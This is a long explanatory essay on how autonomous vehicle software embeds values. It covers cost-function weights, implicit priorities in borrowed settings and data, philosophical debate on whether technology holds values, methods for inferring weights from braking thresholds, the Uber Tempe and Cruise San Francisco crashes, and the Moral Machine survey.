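# How Autonomous Transport Systems Value Human Life and the Environment

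## How a transport system comes to hold values

In an automated car, software does the steering, braking and accelerating. In *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) asked 18 specialists in automated driving to consider one taking a passenger to a morning meeting on a two-way road with a solid double yellow line down the middle. The car comes up behind a cyclist riding at half its speed, and the oncoming lane is empty. The specialists cited the law and the risk of the manoeuvre as reasons to wait behind the cyclist. Their reasons to overtake were the passenger's time and comfort, the drivers stuck behind, the extra emissions from disrupted traffic, and the stress of cycling with a car close behind.

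Each option favours some people over others. Waiting spares the cyclist the danger of a pass but delays the passenger by minutes. A close pass keeps the car almost within its own lane, which suits the passenger and any oncoming traffic but endangers the cyclist. A wide pass gives the cyclist room, but the car breaks a traffic rule and spends some seconds on the wrong side of the road. Software that chooses among these options ranks things people consider worth protecting, which designers call values. The textbook chapter *Designing for Values* says that every design process creates a loose and often implicit ranking of values.

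Public discussion of the ethics of autonomous cars has mostly focused on rare cases, modelled on the trolley problem, in which the car must kill one party or another. Goodall (2016), in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management*, argued that this is a poor model of driving because it offers two options with certain outcomes, while a real driver has many options with uncertain outcomes. A car's position in its lane, the room it leaves a pedestrian and its distance from the vehicle ahead all carry a small risk of a crash. Once software sets these choices, any imbalance in that risk leads to actual crashes.

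### From sensors to a path

An automated vehicle repeats a loop several times a second. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) feed software that estimates what is nearby and how it is moving. Other software predicts where each of those things will be over the next few seconds. The planner then chooses a trajectory, meaning a path with a speed at each moment. The estimates and predictions are uncertain. In one of Goodall's examples, the car has to either change lanes or stay in its lane when the software estimates a 90% probability that a pedestrian is on the pavement, a 70% probability that she will run into the road, and a 98% probability that the blind spot is clear.

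The planner in *Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026) combines two existing planners, one that learned from driving data and one that follows hand-written rules. The rule-based planner generates 15 candidate trajectories by combining five target speeds, from 20% to 100% of the speed limit, with three positions, the centre of the lane and a metre to either side. It assumes that everyone else will hold their present speed and direction, simulates how the car would follow each candidate, and proposes the best. Mosaic then checks both planners' proposals and rejects any that would cause a collision within two seconds. If both fail, the car makes an emergency stop.

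A cost function decides between the proposals that survive. This is a formula that scores each trajectory, and the planner takes the one with the lowest cost. In Mosaic the cost is a score with a minus sign in front, so the lowest cost is the highest score. Three safety scores, for collisions, leaving the drivable area and driving against traffic, multiply the total, so a zero on any of them brings the whole score to zero. A further multiplier marks down trajectories that barely move. What remains is a weighted average of three terms, each between 0 and 1:

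performance = (5 × progress + 7 × time to collision + 2 × comfort) / 14

The numbers 5, 7 and 2 are weights that set how much each term counts. The weights are Mosaic's own, but the scores in this example are invented. If staying behind the cyclist scores 0.6 for progress and 1 for the other two terms, its weighted average is 0.857. If overtaking scores 1 for progress and comfort but 0.7 for time to collision, because the car briefly points at the bicycle, its average is 0.850, so the car waits. If the weight on progress is changed from 5 to 6 in the configuration file, the averages become 0.840 and 0.860, and the car overtakes, favouring the passenger over the cyclist.

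### Values that nobody wrote down

A value is explicit when someone has written it down as a rule, weight, threshold or requirement that others can inspect. Goodall reproduces a table from a Google patent that assigns a magnitude of 100,000 to hitting a pedestrian and 10 to losing a camera's view. The software multiplies each magnitude by the event's probability, so a 0.001% chance of hitting the pedestrian counts as much as a 10% chance of losing the view. Goodall notes that the figures are only examples, but anyone who reads them can object to them. Implicit values are harder to object to. A value is implicit when nobody has stated it to the people it affects, when it came in with borrowed data or default settings, or when it is missing and so counts as zero.

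Some priorities shape what the vehicle does although nobody has stated them. Mosaic's collision score, for example, falls as the predicted overlap with the other party takes up a larger share of the car's own area. A car covers about eight square metres of road and a bicycle about one, so driving over a moving cyclist cannot bring the score below about 0.87, while a full overlap with a car of equal size brings it to zero. Because the formula divides by the car's own area, it penalises hitting a cyclist far less than hitting a car. The two-second check removes many such trajectories beforehand, so the practical effect may be small.

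Engineers can know a system's priorities without the people who use it being told. In *Language-Driven Cost Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (2026), a language model turns a passenger's wishes into weights from 0 to 10. Its instructions require it to explain the changes in simple terms, without mentioning weights, parameters or cost. The passenger hears a description of the driving but never learns how much of one thing the car will now give up for another. Laws can also leave priorities unstated. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) finds that Germany's road traffic act and its regulation on automated driving aim at safety without clearly defining "safety" or "risk". Some of the wording suggests that no risk is tolerable, and some requires only evidence that the vehicle is safer than human-driven ones. The law therefore leaves manufacturers to make a value judgement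 when they choose between those readings.

A transport system can also take on priorities from the components its designers borrow. Both planners inside Mosaic came with the same emergency brake, set at 4.05 metres per second squared. That figure matches the threshold for comfortable braking in nuPlan, the benchmark on which researchers test such planners. Le Large and colleagues judged it too gentle for a last resort and raised it to 8.0. The original brake operated only below 5 metres per second, and from that speed the change cuts the stopping distance from about 3.1 metres to 1.6. The harder brake and a collision check that works at every speed are part of a safety layer that reduced at-fault collisions in simulation from 25 for each planner alone to 16. Perhaps nobody decided that a passenger's comfort should limit an emergency stop, but the original setting had that effect in both planners.

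Data can carry priorities in the same way. *A Geometry-Informed Computer Vision Method for Detecting and Examining Overtaking Vehicles* (2026) used a single consumer camera to measure how much room drivers left when they passed a bicycle. The mean was 169 centimetres, and the closest pass was 88, which would probably be too little room if either the driver or the cyclist swerved slightly. A planner that learns by imitating human drivers could learn the close passes along with the typical ones unless someone filters the recordings or corrects the result.

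The last kind of implicit value comes from omission, because a cost function gives zero weight to whatever it leaves out. The cost function in *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning* (2026) has three terms, which penalise deviation from a reference path, deviation from reference controls, and jerky changes of control. It has no term for fuel, exhaust or noise. Smooth driving may well save energy, but two trajectories that do equally well on the three terms get the same score even if their emissions differ.

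A system's design can also leave people out. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) observe in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* that planners built to minimise risk usually estimate it only from the automated vehicle's point of view. In their simulations, a planner that also estimated risk from other road users' points of view raised the vehicle's own risk by 7.5% to 8.7% and lowered the risk to each other road user by 8.4% to 22.3%. These percentages give some idea of how much an omission can matter, but they may not carry over to real streets, because the simulated road users did not react to the car and the researchers set by hand how well each could predict it.

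Distance from a cyclist is also easy to omit. Time to collision, the measure with the highest weight in Mosaic, becomes infinite as soon as the car no longer points at the bicycle, whether the car will pass two metres or twenty centimetres away. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) describes a scene with a cyclist ahead and dense traffic in the oncoming lane. The baseline planners steered out to pass, and their time to collision rose from 3.2 seconds to infinity. EthicAR, a planner that accounts for risk to others, stayed behind the bicycle.

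A value can be missing from a system's design without anyone having been negligent. Van der Weij, Steinert and colleagues point out in *Value Change and Technological Design* that sustainability was not always a relevant value in the design of energy technologies. Likewise, a cost function written in one decade can lack a term that people consider obvious in the next.

### Constraints and targets

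Once designers know which values are at stake, they can treat them as constraints on a design or as targets, a distinction drawn in *Driving in the Dark* (Stone, Santoni de Sio and Vermaas, 2019). With a constraint, designers check whether the product would conflict with something that matters to the people who use it or are affected by it, and adjust the product until it does not. Value sensitive design partly follows this pattern. With a target, the value helps define the product from the start, alongside its technical functions. In the paper's example, a new bridge has to carry certain flows of traffic, but a city may also want it to be inclusive, so providing room for pedestrians and cyclists becomes part of its purpose.

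For the car behind the cyclist, a constraint might forbid passing closer than 1.5 metres. A car that passes at 1.51 metres satisfies it, and nothing in the design makes the car leave more room. A target would be that people feel safe cycling on roads that automated cars use, which could change speeds, following distances and perhaps the choice of route. Targets require more of the system, but they are also easier to override. If cyclists' comfort is one weighted term among several, enough progress along the route can outweigh it, whereas a firm minimum distance applies however much the passenger would gain from a closer pass. A designer may want both a constraint and a target for the same value.

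Stone and colleagues apply the distinction to artificial light at night. Their weaker claim is that automated vehicles should reduce the harm from road lighting, and their stronger claim is that vehicles and roads together should actively promote darkness. The stronger claim also covers streetlights and car parks, since a transport system includes more than its vehicles. The double yellow line in the opening scene marks a road authority's judgement about risk and delay. Routing software for a ship weighs arrival time against fuel when it sets a speed, and the dispatcher of a driverless taxi fleet weighs a customer's wait against the distance that cars run empty. The workshop report *Assured Autonomy* (2020) also covers urban aircraft, spacecraft and smart cities, and argues that a software bug in any such system may also violate law and morality.

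### Whether a machine can have values at all

Some philosophers would object to saying that a transport system holds values, because they think only people have values and a car or a cost function is a neutral instrument. Kroes and van de Poel (2014) argue in *Can technology embody values?* that an artefact does embody a value if its designed features can serve that value and do so because someone designed them to. Their example is a sea dike. Its function is to protect people from floods, which one can hardly separate from the value of safety. A knife's function, by contrast, is to cut, which can be separated from any health or pleasure that eventually results.

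The philosopher Joseph Pitt makes the fullest case that technology is value-neutral. In *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, Miller reconstructs his argument and then attacks it. Pitt reasons that if artefacts contained values in any serious sense, we could find them by inspection, and that we cannot. His test case is a set of low road bridges on Long Island. The planner Robert Moses allegedly specified their height to keep buses, and with them Black passengers, away from the beaches, though historians dispute the story. Pitt argues that a drawing of such a bridge shows its height and the depth of its roadbed, but that none of these numbers is a value.

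Miller answers that we identify values by asking for reasons. An artefact embodies a value if its function is value-laden, certain physical features are necessary to perform that function well, and those features have no other reasonable justification. High dividers on a city bench, which stop homeless people from lying down, pass this test. Miller also defines a value as anything that serves as a basis for ranking some states of affairs above others. A weight in a cost function fits that definition almost literally, so an engineer asked where the value is can point to the 7 that multiplies time to collision. Pitt could reply that the 7 merely records an endorsement that still belongs to some engineers.

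Whether technology is neutral matters to designers largely because it affects who is responsible. Miller argues that belief in neutrality lets engineers leave moral questions to the users of their products. That is at least plausible for a knife, since the user decides what to cut, but the passenger in an automated car does not choose how much space it leaves a cyclist. So even if Pitt is right that only people have values, the relevant people here are mostly those who built and tuned the planner. Tolksdorf and colleagues likewise find that balancing interests now falls primarily to the designer.

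Kroes and van de Poel's account has its own difficulty here, because it requires an intention. If nobody meant to put comfort ahead of an emergency stop, their account implies that the planners with the gentle brake did not embody that priority, even though they braked in accordance with it. A defender can say that once a harmful pattern is known, leaving the design alone becomes a choice, and the designer has a duty to change it. That seems right, but someone has to find the pattern first. An auditor therefore needs the broader notion of implicit value, which covers any priority that a design's behavior reflects, whether or not its makers intended it.

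### Lives with and without names

The people who set a weight almost never meet the person it will affect. Suppose that each time a car passes a cyclist at a certain distance, there is a 1 in 100 million chance of killing the cyclist, and that a fleet makes 500 million such passes a year. The fleet can be expected to kill five cyclists a year, but nobody can say in advance which ones. Their lives are called statistical lives, while an identified life is that of a particular person in known danger, such as a cyclist who has just fallen in front of the car.

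Governments assign a monetary value to preventing one statistical death ($9.4 million in the American guidance that Goodall cites) and use it to decide which safety improvements are worth paying for. Goodall warns against applying that reasoning to cases where death is nearly certain. Nobody gains the right to kill by paying that amount, and most people don't use it to decide whether to rescue trapped miners. He suggests that the value a vehicle's software places on a life should rise steeply, and more than proportionally, as death becomes more likely.

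The suggestion matches how people feel about rescue, but it can lead to more expected deaths. Suppose a system must choose between a 50% chance of killing one person and a 1% chance of killing each of 60 others. The expected deaths are 0.5 and 0.6, so a system that minimizes expected deaths would endanger the one person. With a steep enough curve, it would instead endanger the 60, who will probably never know that they were at risk.

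## Finding the values already built into a design

An auditor who wants to know the priorities built into a vehicle's software can start with its configuration files, if the manufacturer will share them. But the files may not state those priorities explicitly. The two planners inside Mosaic limited emergency braking to a comfortable level, yet no line in either ranked comfort above safety. The auditor can instead infer priorities from the vehicle's behaviour. If a car brakes hard for a shape that is very probably a plastic bag, its design gives much less weight to avoiding a needless stop than to avoiding hitting a child, and an auditor who sees enough such decisions can estimate the relative weights.

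*Ethics2vec* (Bontempi, 2025) gives a formula for finding the values built into a design. The method assumes that the design is the best one possible under some set of priorities, then solves for those priorities. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from recorded behaviour, makes a similar assumption.

### What a braking threshold implies

Suppose a car's software scores each object ahead by how closely it resembles a pedestrian, and the car brakes when the score reaches a threshold. The car can brake for nothing or fail to brake for a person. Lowering the threshold means the car misses fewer pedestrians but brakes needlessly more often.

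A ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve shows this trade-off. Its vertical axis is the true positive rate (TPR), the share of real pedestrians for whom the car brakes. Its horizontal axis is the false positive rate (FPR), the share of harmless objects for which it brakes. Each threshold gives one point on the curve. The curve runs from the bottom left, where the threshold is so high that the car never brakes and both rates are 0, to the top right, where the threshold is so low that the car always brakes and both rates are 1. A good detector's curve climbs steeply and then flattens, because lowering the threshold at first makes the car brake for many more pedestrians with few false alarms, but lowering it further adds hardly any more pedestrians. The slope at a point is the gain in TPR for each unit of extra FPR.

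Now let N be the loss from a needless brake and M the loss from a missed pedestrian. The average loss per object is

average loss = N × FPR × P(no pedestrian) + M × (1 − TPR) × P(pedestrian)

At the threshold that minimises this average, a tiny further change makes no difference, because the added loss from needless braking cancels the saving from missing fewer pedestrians:

N × P(no pedestrian) × change in FPR = M × P(pedestrian) × change in TPR

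Dividing through gives Bontempi's result:

N / M = slope × P(pedestrian) / P(no pedestrian)

If a car's threshold sits where the ROC curve has a slope of 2, and one object in a thousand on its roads is a pedestrian, a needless brake counts 2 × 0.001 / 0.999, or about 0.002, times as much as a missed pedestrian. A missed pedestrian therefore counts about 500 times as much as a needless brake. Counting gives the same figure. A million objects include 1,000 pedestrians. If engineers lower the threshold until the false positive rate rises by 0.0001, the car brakes needlessly about 100 more times. The true positive rate rises by 0.0002, so the car detects 0.2 more pedestrians on average, or one for every 500 needless brakes. Engineers who lower the threshold no further have in effect decided that detecting the next pedestrian is not worth more than 500 needless brakes.

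If the same car, with the same threshold and curve, drives where one object in a hundred is a pedestrian, the ratio falls to about 50, even though the software is unchanged. Bontempi's example is a car trained over millions of kilometres in the Arizona desert and then used in central Naples. An Italian driver who accepts its driving style implicitly puts a lower weight on human life than the American designers intended.

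The slope of the curve at the threshold where the car starts to brake is how many times more likely a pedestrian is than a harmless object to get exactly that score. In the first setting, a score at the threshold means a chance of about 1 in 500 that the object is a person. In the second, it means a chance of about 1 in 50, and the car doesn't brake if the chance is lower. To restore the ratio of 500, engineers would have to lower the threshold until the slope fell to about 0.2, and passengers would experience many more needless stops. The example also assumes the curve is the same in both settings, which is unlikely because crowds and scooters would probably make the detector less reliable. An auditor would therefore have to repeat the measurement for each operational design domain, meaning the conditions of road, weather, speed and time for which engineers built the system.

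Bontempi tried the method on 20 simulated agents, each tuned to a different ratio of losses, and could reconstruct the ratios from test data by assuming that scores follow one bell curve for real positives and another for negatives. The printed formula for the slope leaves out the widths of the two curves, so it is exact only when the widths are equal. Outsiders face a more practical obstacle, because a log of when a car braked and whether anyone was there gives only a single point on the ROC curve. To find the slope at that point, an auditor also needs the scores, which are inside the software.

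### From one decision to a whole drive

A car's speed varies continuously, so Bontempi replaces the two error rates with a list of risks that matter to the user, such as an accident, a late arrival, an uncomfortable ride or a fine. At each moment the auditor measures how much each risk would change if the car went slightly faster. In an invented example, another kilometre per hour would raise the chance of an accident by 0.00001 and lower the chance of arriving late by 0.01. A car that holds its speed at that point treats an accident as 1,000 times as bad as lateness, because it would do better to speed up if accidents counted for less than that and to slow down if they counted for more. Economists use the same reasoning to estimate the price that drivers implicitly put on a life.

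For a whole trip with these two risks, the condition for the best control law (equation 16 in the paper) gives

weight on accidents / weight on lateness = −(sum of changes in lateness risk) / (sum of changes in accident risk)

The formula has a minus sign because lateness risk falls as speed rises. It divides one sum by another, whereas the paper's equation 17, as printed, divides at each time step and then adds the results. If the ratio is 1,000 at each of four time steps, the first method gives 1,000 and the printed formula gives 4,000. Under the printed formula, a longer journey alone would make a car appear to give more weight to accidents, so an auditor should work from equation 16.

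In the paper's simulation, a car has four hours to cover 250 kilometres under each of ten speed laws. Its accident risk depends only on its speed, and its risk of lateness depends on the time and distance left. Two numbers describe each law, the average change in each risk for a small increase in speed. Under the most aggressive laws, going faster adds a lot of accident risk and removes little risk of lateness, so only a heavy weight on punctuality could justify them. The most careful laws add a little accident risk only when this greatly reduces the risk of lateness. The speeds alone are enough to rank the laws, so the method would be most useful for calculating the ratio between each law's weights on safety and punctuality, but Bontempi doesn't report these weights.

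### Where the inference can go wrong

The formula returns a ratio for any design, including a bad one, and that ratio can be far from anything the designers believe. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) shows this for reinforcement learning, in which software learns to drive by trial and error from a numerical reward. If each kilometre gains one point, a collision loses 100 and standing still gains nothing, then driving scores better than standing still as long as the car crashes less than once per 100 kilometres. The paper calculates this break-even point for a set of published reward functions. Under even the most cautious of them, driving would score better than standing still for a car that crashes 2,000 times as often as drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17.

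Presumably none of those designers thinks such a car belongs on the road. One defence is that a lenient penalty lets the software gather experience instead of learning never to move. *Reward (Mis)design* replies that the penalty needed for this depends on how well the software drives at the time, whereas the definition of good driving should not change as the driver improves. So even a weight that a designer wrote down can be a poor guide to what the designer values.

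Learned driving software may not contain a weight that anyone chose. *Pseudo-Expert Regularized Offline RL for End-to-End Autonomous Driving in Photorealistic Closed-Loop Environments* (2025) trained driving policies on different sets of recorded behaviour. Policies trained on more random data tended to complete more of their ordinary routes but collide more often in dangerous scenarios, while those trained on more monotonous data tended to do the reverse. The researchers suspect that the mix of data made the software overestimate how well things turn out when the car keeps going. An auditor could still calculate a ratio that describes how such a car treats people, but the ratio would not reflect anyone's judgement.

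Some designs are wasteful, in that another setting would make them safer without making trips slower or less comfortable. No set of positive weights makes a wasteful design the best one. The remaining designs, which can't be improved on one value without doing worse on another, form the Pareto frontier. *Learning the Pareto Space of Multi-Objective Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a way to map trade-offs among safety, efficiency and interaction from the behaviour of automated vehicles in real traffic. An auditor could use such a map to check whether a vehicle is near the frontier before solving for its weights.

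The method also needs a complete list of criteria. If an auditor includes only accidents and lateness, slowing down will always look like a choice made for safety, even if the engineers slowed the car to save energy. Adding emissions leaves the auditor with two unknown ratios and only one equation, so the auditor then needs observations from different situations, such as empty roads where speed changes fuel use a good deal and accident risk very little.

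A single label can also hide several kinds of harm. Needless braking can affect safety as well as comfort. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2024) covers 1,194 driverless taxis that could brake unexpectedly when a vehicle or cyclist came up fast behind them. The company identified eight collisions that may be related, though it disputed the regulator's conclusion and said its cars braked unexpectedly much less often than human drivers do. The harm from failing to detect a pedestrian varies too. According to *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), some reward functions vary the penalty by the kind of road user the car hits, and one proposal takes account of the car's speed at the time.

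The hardest assumption to check is probably that the risks are known. Bontempi supplies them in the simulation, but an auditor has to estimate them on a real road. An auditor who counts one pedestrian per thousand objects gets a ratio of 500 from a slope of 2. If the designers believed the figure was one in ten thousand, the same threshold reflects a ratio of 5,000. Behaviour alone doesn't show whether they valued life highly but underestimated how common pedestrians are, or estimated this correctly and valued life less. An auditor therefore also needs evidence of what the designers knew.

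### The choice between fast and accurate

Some of a design's priorities show in how long its computers wait before acting. *Fast or Accurate?* (Cooper and Levy, 2022) describes an automated car as a distributed system, a network of computers that each hold part of the information. One camera may detect a pedestrian before another does. The car can take time to reconcile the two, or act at once on information that may be wrong. Other systems involve the same trade-off. A cash machine makes the customer wait until the bank's computers agree on the balance, while a social media site shows comments immediately, sometimes out of order.

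How long an autonomous car should check what it senses before acting depends on where it is. If there may be a pedestrian far ahead on an empty country road, it may be safer to take longer and be sure, but in a busy city an extra half-second of checking could be catastrophic. Cooper and Levy compare the choice to a dial that should move with the context. They warn that if policymakers treat it as a technical detail, manufacturers will decide a question of public safety without public debate.

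Their argument exposes a gap in the threshold formula. Waiting for more data generally improves the detector, which raises the whole ROC curve, but it leaves the car less road in which to stop. At 45 miles per hour, a car covers 20 metres every second. Bontempi's formula treats the curve as fixed, so it leaves out the value judgement about how long to wait. An auditor should therefore measure the delay between detection and braking as well as the threshold.

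### Uber in Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, had access to the car's data and design. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes what the software did, in places to a tenth of a second.

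The car was travelling at 44 miles per hour when it first detected the woman, 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, and later as a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian. Each time the software changed the label, it discarded the record of her movement, so it kept predicting that she would stay put or travel along the next lane. It determined only 1.2 seconds before impact that she was in the car's path and that the car could no longer steer around her.

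Cooper and Levy treat the crash as a failure to resolve conflicting sensor data, which they say lasted over six seconds, slightly longer than in the NTSB's timeline. They point out that the road was otherwise empty, so slowing while the software was unsure would probably have been safe. That seems right, but the software also contained a deliberate delay. If avoiding a crash required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or applying the brakes more abruptly than a set limit, the software withheld braking for one second, during which it could check the hazard or the human operator could take over. Uber told investigators it feared that false alarms would make the car carry out extreme manoeuvres for no reason.

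After that second, the car would brake as hard as the design allowed only if that could still prevent the crash. Otherwise it would sound an alert and begin to slow gradually. It would not brake hard just to make a collision less severe, so the design gave no weight to hitting someone at a lower speed once a crash seemed unavoidable. The car struck the woman at 39 miles per hour.

A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that even if the car had started braking 1.2 seconds before impact, it would have hit her at about 35 miles per hour, because the limit on how abruptly it could brake kept the braking force from building up quickly enough. Uber later quadrupled that limit. That change alone would have reduced the impact speed to the low twenties.

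The software alone does not show that Uber valued smooth driving above a pedestrian's life. Uber's main safeguard in an emergency was the operator, so a ratio calculated only from the software would leave out half of the system. The NTSB gave the operator's distraction by her phone as the probable cause of the crash. Uber also had a safety reason to avoid needless braking, since in 25 of its test cars' 37 earlier crashes and incidents, another vehicle rear-ended the test car. However, the software did not alert the operator when the one-second delay began, and a few months before the crash Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, which let it run more test cars.

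After the crash, Uber phased out the delay and allowed hard braking to reduce the severity of a collision. It reported no increase in false alarms, which suggests that the original design could have been safer without causing more of them. If so, any price of a life derived from the delay would partly measure poor engineering. The report does not prove that the delay had been useless, because the engineers had also changed how the software predicted people's movements, and the new tests ran at no more than 25 miles per hour, compared with 45 before.

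Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize between competing commands. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, the factory system avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations and hit her at under 10 miles per hour in the other three. Engineers solved both problems after the crash, but until then the design had in effect put ease of development ahead of a layer of protection.

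The NTSB's access to Uber helps to separate values from beliefs. The software did not treat crossing mid-block as a goal a pedestrian might have, although the company knew about the risk. Uber trained its operators to expect jaywalkers, and operators told investigators that they met them routinely. From the software's behaviour alone, one might have guessed that the designers thought such crossings too rare to matter.

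### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi struck her at nearly 19 miles per hour, ran over her and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later, it moved off again towards the side of the road, dragging her underneath it for about 20 feet. Remote staff were connected within five seconds of the impact, but the taxi was already pulling over by then. Koopman (2024) pieced this timeline together in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* from reports that Cruise had commissioned.

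Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) describes the manoeuvre as meant to "minimize safety risks and other disruption". The phrase covers both injured people and blocked traffic but doesn't specify how to weigh one against the other. According to the company, the software misclassified the crash as a side impact, so the car pulled over when it should have stayed where it was.

That was a factual mistake, but acting on it immediately reflected a choice of priorities. Waiting a few seconds would have briefly blocked a lane and given a person time to look. Koopman suggests that criticism of robotaxis for blocking traffic may have led the designers to favour moving at once, which is plausible, but the public evidence is inconclusive. The industry calls the goal of such a manoeuvre a "minimal risk condition", which is misleading because the term refers to a stable stop, even if a lower-risk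 option is available.

The seconds before the crash are at least as informative. The pedestrian had first walked across the taxi's lane in a crosswalk. During the 2.6 seconds she was in that lane, the car sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 miles per hour because its software correctly predicted that she would be gone when it arrived. Koopman notes, however, that California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk, and that accelerating leaves less time to react to surprises. The pedestrian came back into the lane 0.78 seconds before impact. According to the engineering analysis that Koopman cites, the car would have avoided her if it had braked immediately, but it sent its braking command about half a second later.

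An auditor could have observed that acceleration on an ordinary day, before anyone was hurt. Crashes are rare and involve unusual circumstances. Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury would occur once every 10 to 100 million miles. One crash can therefore reveal a rule in the software, but it is little evidence of how often the rule matters.

Crash evidence also depends on the company's honesty. Cruise's first written report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, left out the dragging, so anyone relying on it would have had no reason to examine what the car did after it stopped. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California announced in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* that the company had accepted responsibility for a false record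 and would pay a $500,000 fine.

Ordinary encounters leave a much larger record. NHTSA closed its investigation of Cruise after the company had stopped operating. The agency's *ODI Resume* (2025) counted 1,113 reports of conflicts between Cruise's cars and pedestrians, only five of which involved a collision.

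## Learning values from what people say and how they drive

An auditor can work out a design's priorities without knowing whether they are right. To judge that, designers need evidence of what people want protected. They can ask people, record how people drive, or let passengers choose. These methods can produce different results for the same street, partly because they draw on different people. A survey captures the views of those who answer it, while a traffic recording shows how much room drivers left a cyclist but not how much the cyclist wanted.

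### The Moral Machine

The largest survey on the ethics of driverless cars was an online game called the Moral Machine. From June 2016, players saw pictures of a driverless car in an unavoidable crash and chose which of two groups should die. They made 39.6 million decisions in 233 countries and territories, as Awad, Dsouza and colleagues report in *The Moral Machine Experiment* (2018).

Users faced 13 dilemmas per session. One was random, and the other 12 tested six characteristics of the victims, with two dilemmas each for sex, age, fitness, social status, number, and species (human or pet). The software also varied whether the car had to swerve, whether one group was inside it, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. The researchers separated the effects of these nine factors with conjoint analysis, a statistical method that estimates how much each feature affects people's choices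 when several features vary at once.

The strongest preferences worldwide were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The probability of sparing young characters was 0.49 higher than of sparing old ones, so users choosing between the two groups saved the young about three times in four. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies* lists the weaker preferences in descending order: sparing people who obey the law, people of high status, people of healthy weight, women, and pedestrians over passengers, then letting the car continue on its course.

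The researchers grouped 130 countries by their answers and found three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe, the Eastern one includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern one contains Latin America, France and some places with French influence. The preference for the young was weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. The Southern cluster also had a much weaker preference for humans over pets than the others. Users from countries with a weaker rule of law were more lenient towards people crossing illegally. The sample was self-selected, and Awad and colleagues warn policymakers not to treat the results as definitive evidence of what societies want.

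Designers can't copy these results into a cost function. The 0.49 gap for age mixes how many people prefer to save the young with how strongly they prefer it. If everyone valued a child's life just 1% more than an old person's and the two options were otherwise equal, everyone would save the child, and the gap would be 1. The preference for humans over animals is also limited, because the animals were cats and dogs and the alternative was always a human death. Designers can't use it to decide how hard a car should brake for a deer, or how many seconds of delay are justified to spare a hedgehog. None of the nine factors covered delay or emissions.

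The answers also depended on how the question was worded. The psychologists Bigman and Gray asked people directly whether cars should save children, save elderly people, or treat their lives equally, and about 80% chose equal treatment. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues point out in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* that the first two options contained the word "kill" and the third did not. When Bigman and Gray used a less favourable wording in a second study, support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half the questions.

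The Moral Machine also let users state their preferences explicitly. After a session, they could move nine sliders to show how much each factor should matter, with the midpoint meaning equal treatment. Among the 585,531 users who moved at least one slider, the preference for the young remained strong, but the preference for people of high status disappeared. Apparently many users had favoured executives over homeless people in the game without endorsing that preference. However, each slider started at the software's estimate of that user's preference, which probably pulled the answers towards the game's results.

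Some of the same researchers later studied dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save several. *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) analyzed 70,000 responses and found the same broad pattern of preferences in every country, though their strength varied. People were less willing to accept the sacrifice in countries with low relational mobility, where it is hard to replace friends and associates.

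### The case against crash dilemmas

Goodall's objection, that real driving offers many options with uncertain outcomes, is one of several. *Doubting Driverless Dilemmas* argues that the scenarios are too contrived to be useful and should not inform engineering or policy. In *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem*, Davnall (2019) argues from how tyres and brakes work that braking in a straight line is always less risky than swerving, given how little the car can know about the outcome. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich adds that extreme cases distract from ordinary ones, such as how to approach a crosswalk, on which a whole city has to agree. *Driving phronesis as a milestone for engineering autonomous vehicles* observes that people who decide how cars drive in San Francisco or Guangzhou must take criminal law into account, although philosophers can ignore it when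 they test a principle.

Keeling (2019) argues in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* that the dilemmas are useful even if they never happen. An idealised case can reveal which features of an action matter morally, just as the ideal gas law describes real gases well even though no real gas consists of particles without size. Suppose a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd. An automated car could brake and let the crash happen, or accelerate into the motorcyclist, killing him but saving the crowd. If avoiding harm were all that mattered, the car would have to ram him. Most people would presumably reject that, so something else must matter too, perhaps the difference between killing and letting die.

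Keeling answers the point about uncertainty similarly. Better estimates of probability don't measure how bad each outcome is, so someone still has to decide that.

This argument seems right, but it defends dilemmas as a way to test theories, which requires only one good counterexample. It gives designers little reason to use the average of millions of answers as a set of weights. The averages also don't fit Keeling's example very well, since the preference for letting the car stay on course was the weakest of the nine. That may be because the game offered only swerving or continuing. *Trolleys, crashes, and perception* reports another survey in which people preferred the car to stay in its lane and make an emergency stop by default, whether or not this produced the best outcome.

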